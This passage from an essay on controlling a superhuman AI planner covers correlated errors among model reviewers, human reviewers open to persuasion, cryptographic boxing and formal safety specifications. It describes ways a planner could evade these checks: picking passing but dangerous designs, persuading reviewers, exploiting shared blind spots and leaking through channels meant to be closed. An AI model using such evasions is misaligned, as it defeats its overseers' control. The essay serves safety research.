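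Knight and Leveson rejected, with 99% confidence, the hypothesis that the versions failed independently, but warned that the result might not extend to other programs. The versions were short, at most 1,004 lines, and students wrote them. After supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, the pair published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. No more than eight of the 27 versions failed on any test, so a vote among all of them would have been right every time. But the tests were random, and a planner that knew the two cases where eight versions failed could submit those.

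*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that interest in the method has revived because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. Language models probably have more in common than the students did, since companies train them on overlapping text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random would give 33%, though people would probably also agree more often than that, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

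Voting does not always help, either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote misses the right answer when the other models agree on a wrong one.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate forecasters cuts the variance of the error by 67% if their errors are independent, but by only 15% if the correlation is 0.77. Among human forecasters the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from earlier work with other questions.

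Nobody in these studies was trying to make the models fail together. A planner that searches for plans whose flaws every reviewer misses would find shared failures much more often than a random sample of questions does.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another. Each grader overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated more accurate models because it marked down right answers to questions that it got wrong. A reviewer less capable than the planner could likewise approve errors that it shares and reject good ideas that it cannot follow.

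Several AI systems count as separate parties only to the extent that their failures are separate. Hirt and Maurer's rule, which lets a designer list the groups that might fail together, gives a cautious way to count them. Suppose the laboratory uses nine models from three companies as reviewers and puts each company's models in one group. The three groups include every reviewer, so no errorless protocol can protect against a malicious group. Adding a fourth company makes such a protocol possible if only one company's models fail at a time. Two companies that trained their models on the same data may have to count as one group.

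Testing cannot settle whether systems are independent when the stakes are very high. Butler and Finelli reached this conclusion at NASA about software that people's lives depend on, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. To be 95% confident that three reviewers fail together on fewer than one plan in a billion, the laboratory would have to watch them review about 3 billion plans without a joint failure. The plans would also have to resemble the ones the planner will submit.

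### People as reviewers

Replacing some of the AI reviewers with people would make the group more diverse, but Tegmark and Omohundro expect that advanced AI systems will be able to manipulate people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail. They also warn that giving great power to a small group makes its members targets.

A threshold protects better against bribery than against persuasion. Each additional bribe costs money and might be reported, whereas one misleading argument can persuade all seven reviewers. The laboratory could choose its reviewers at random from a large pool after the planner has submitted its plan, so that the planner could not tailor its argument to particular people. It could also keep the reviewers from conferring until they have voted, so that one persuaded reviewer could not win over the rest. But every reviewer would still read the same plan, so a misleading argument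 in it could persuade them all.

In some designs, people do not decide whether to allow each action. Tegmark and Omohundro want secure hardware to check precise conditions before a dangerous machine can act. Wang and colleagues give speed as one reason for such designs, since a person needs at least 100 milliseconds to act and a processor core can carry out hundreds of millions of instructions in that time. But people still write the rules in both designs and approve changes to them. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that a fixed voting procedure could govern updates, and a planner could try to persuade the voters to change a rule it cannot break.

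### Channels, randomness and isolation

The proof about tags does not apply if the planner wrote the robot's random number generator or can read the memory of three reviewers. Equipment can also behave differently from the model in the proof, as the blinded detectors did in quantum key distribution.

Isolation is especially hard to establish because it means that no path exists. Engineers can close the paths they have thought of, but a more capable planner may think of others. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

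Wang and colleagues deal with part of this problem by assumption. They put the AI and the system it controls on physically separate devices and leave hardware attacks out of their threat model. Their guarantee covers a planner with infinite intelligence, but only if it attacks through software and networks. It would not cover, for example, a planner that gets a technician to plug in the wrong cable.

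Tegmark and Omohundro do include hardware, and they list much of the work as unsolved. They want proof that a device will detect every physically possible form of tampering, using sensors for things like temperature, magnetic fields and radiation, and then erase its keys. They acknowledge that an attacker could disable such a device by triggering the erasure. They mention Intel's SGX as a step towards secure hardware, although researchers had extracted its keys five years earlier.

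### Running the planner under encryption

In 2010 Paul Christiano, who later helped to devise debate, suggested using cryptography to provide the isolation. His idea relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program on encrypted data and get an encrypted result without decrypting anything along the way. In outline, the operators would do the following:

1. They encrypt the AI and all the information it needs, and run it on a computer that does not have the secret key.
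2. The AI produces an answer, which is also encrypted.
3. A program checks the answer under encryption, and the operators decrypt a single bit that tells them whether it passed.
4. If it passed, they make use of the answer. If not, they delete it unread.

A computer gives off heat and radio waves that depend on the numbers it processes, and a very capable AI might find a way to exploit these emissions. Here, those numbers are all encrypted. No feasible test can tell an encrypted run of one program from an encrypted run of another, so an AI that had a noticeable effect on the outside world through these emissions would have broken the encryption. The operators therefore no longer have to find every leak from the AI's own computation.

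In exchange, the operators must assume that lattice problems are hard, because the known schemes rely on them. Most practical schemes use structured lattice problems, whose hardness has looked less certain since November. The operators also need the secret key in steps 3 and 4, and Christiano recognised that the computer using the key might leak it. The encryption also slows the computation enormously. The box replaces many physical assumptions with a mathematical one, which is an improvement only if the mathematical assumption is safer than the physical ones.

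It also needs a test that a computer can carry out. In Christiano's example, the AI has to design a second AI that is certifiably friendly to people. Readers objected that certifying this would be incredibly difficult. Christiano agreed that it probably would be, but thought it might be easier than designing such an AI.

Even a good test leaves the AI some influence if several answers pass. If the operators ask for the prime factors of a number, there is only one right answer, and the AI can only supply it or withhold it. If they ask for a chemical plant design and a million designs pass, the AI chooses which one they see. Suppose ten of those designs are dangerous in a way the test misses. Picking a design at random would give a dangerous one once in 100,000 times, whereas an AI that knows which designs are dangerous can supply one every time.

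Christiano's follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, describes a hypothetical genie far more intelligent than all human scientists and engineers combined. The genie wants to destroy civilisation, but it can speak only through a filter its owner controls. Asking such an adversary questions that have one checkable answer is much safer than making open-ended requests, but most of the work people would want from a planner is open-ended.

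### Writing down what counts as harm

The laboratory's argument assumes that no plan that passes the safety test does the harm in question. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes what would make such an assumption credible. Its approach combines a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability of breaking it.

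*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks safety specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 1, a group of people judge safety by intuition. At level 3, engineers write formal rules for limited properties, as they already do for collision avoidance in robots. Level 7 would encode everything people might want in every situation.

Some useful properties are easy to state, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's example that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. A planner could steal a password without violating this property, but it rules out a whole class of attacks.

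Suppose instead that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on the person who gets it and what they do next, so the specification would need a detailed model of the world. The developers could require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also often disagree about what counts as harm.

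Dalrymple and colleagues suggest replacing a broad concept such as harm with a narrower one that engineers can measure. In automated medical research, for example, a specification could limit how potent a pathogen the system may identify. This makes the claim provable, but the measure can miss some harms. A planner that gains from a harmful plan could look for one that still meets the specification, such as a plan using a mild pathogen that spreads very easily.

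Wang and colleagues assume that people can write rules that adequately cover the risks they foresee, and can update those rules later. This assumption suits cars because engineers have a century of accidents to learn from. It is less suited to a superhuman planner, whose plans may contain risks that nobody foresaw, and updating the rules does not help if the first accident is irreversible.

### Modelling the world

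Tegmark and Omohundro argue that anything less than a proof is unsafe. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a safety property that has no proof from a set of axioms is false in some model of those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro expect a capable attacker to find the violation.

In principle, axioms can completely describe a computer with a fixed program and finite memory, so any property of it that has no proof must fail on some input. But the shortest proof of a true property may be far too long to find or check. The axioms for a chemical plant are incomplete, so a missing proof may only mean that the engineers left out a relevant fact.

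Critics doubt that anyone can write adequate axioms for the physical world. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), suggests that a proof could become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised". He also suspects that any system simple enough to analyse would need an infeasible amount of computation to run.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer to the point about physics. Current theories are extremely accurate in ordinary conditions, and a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. Facts that nobody can derive from physical laws are a bigger problem. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on such facts about human cells.

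One reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a 1,000-step plan, this bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and about 99.9% if ε is one in a million. The bound is useful only if ε holds for the plan that the planner actually submits.

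They also argue that an AI that can carry out a complicated, dangerous plan must predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. That may be so, but an accurate model inside the planner does not help reviewers who cannot read it. If the reviewers ask an AI to write the model out, they have another claim to check, although they can at least compare the model's predictions with experiments.

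Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model makes them explicit. I expect even critics of formal methods to accept this.

Explicit assumptions help because an outside chemist can spot a wrong reaction rate in a written model, but not a wrong intuition that a reviewer never wrote down.

About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, and better theoretical models later brought the failure rate below 0.4% a decade. But unlike the traffic on a bridge, a planner's proposals might concentrate on the mistakes in a model.

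For some parts of the world, such as human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues would have the model list everything that might happen rather than predict what will. The verifier would then have to show that the plan is safe in every case. For the chemical plant, the list could include a worker jamming a valve half open. With a longer list, the reviewers need to know less about people, but fewer plans will pass.

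Designers can also reduce how much of the world they have to model. The laboratory could give its robot only 20 reagents, and then proving that a plan uses nothing else would require no chemistry. Whether some mixture of those reagents is dangerous is still a question about chemistry, and the planner may know the answer when the reviewers do not. There are 21,699 ways to combine up to five of the 20, few enough to test in small quantities beforehand. Temperature, order and timing multiply that number, so the laboratory would have to fix most of them in advance, which also limits what the planner can discover.
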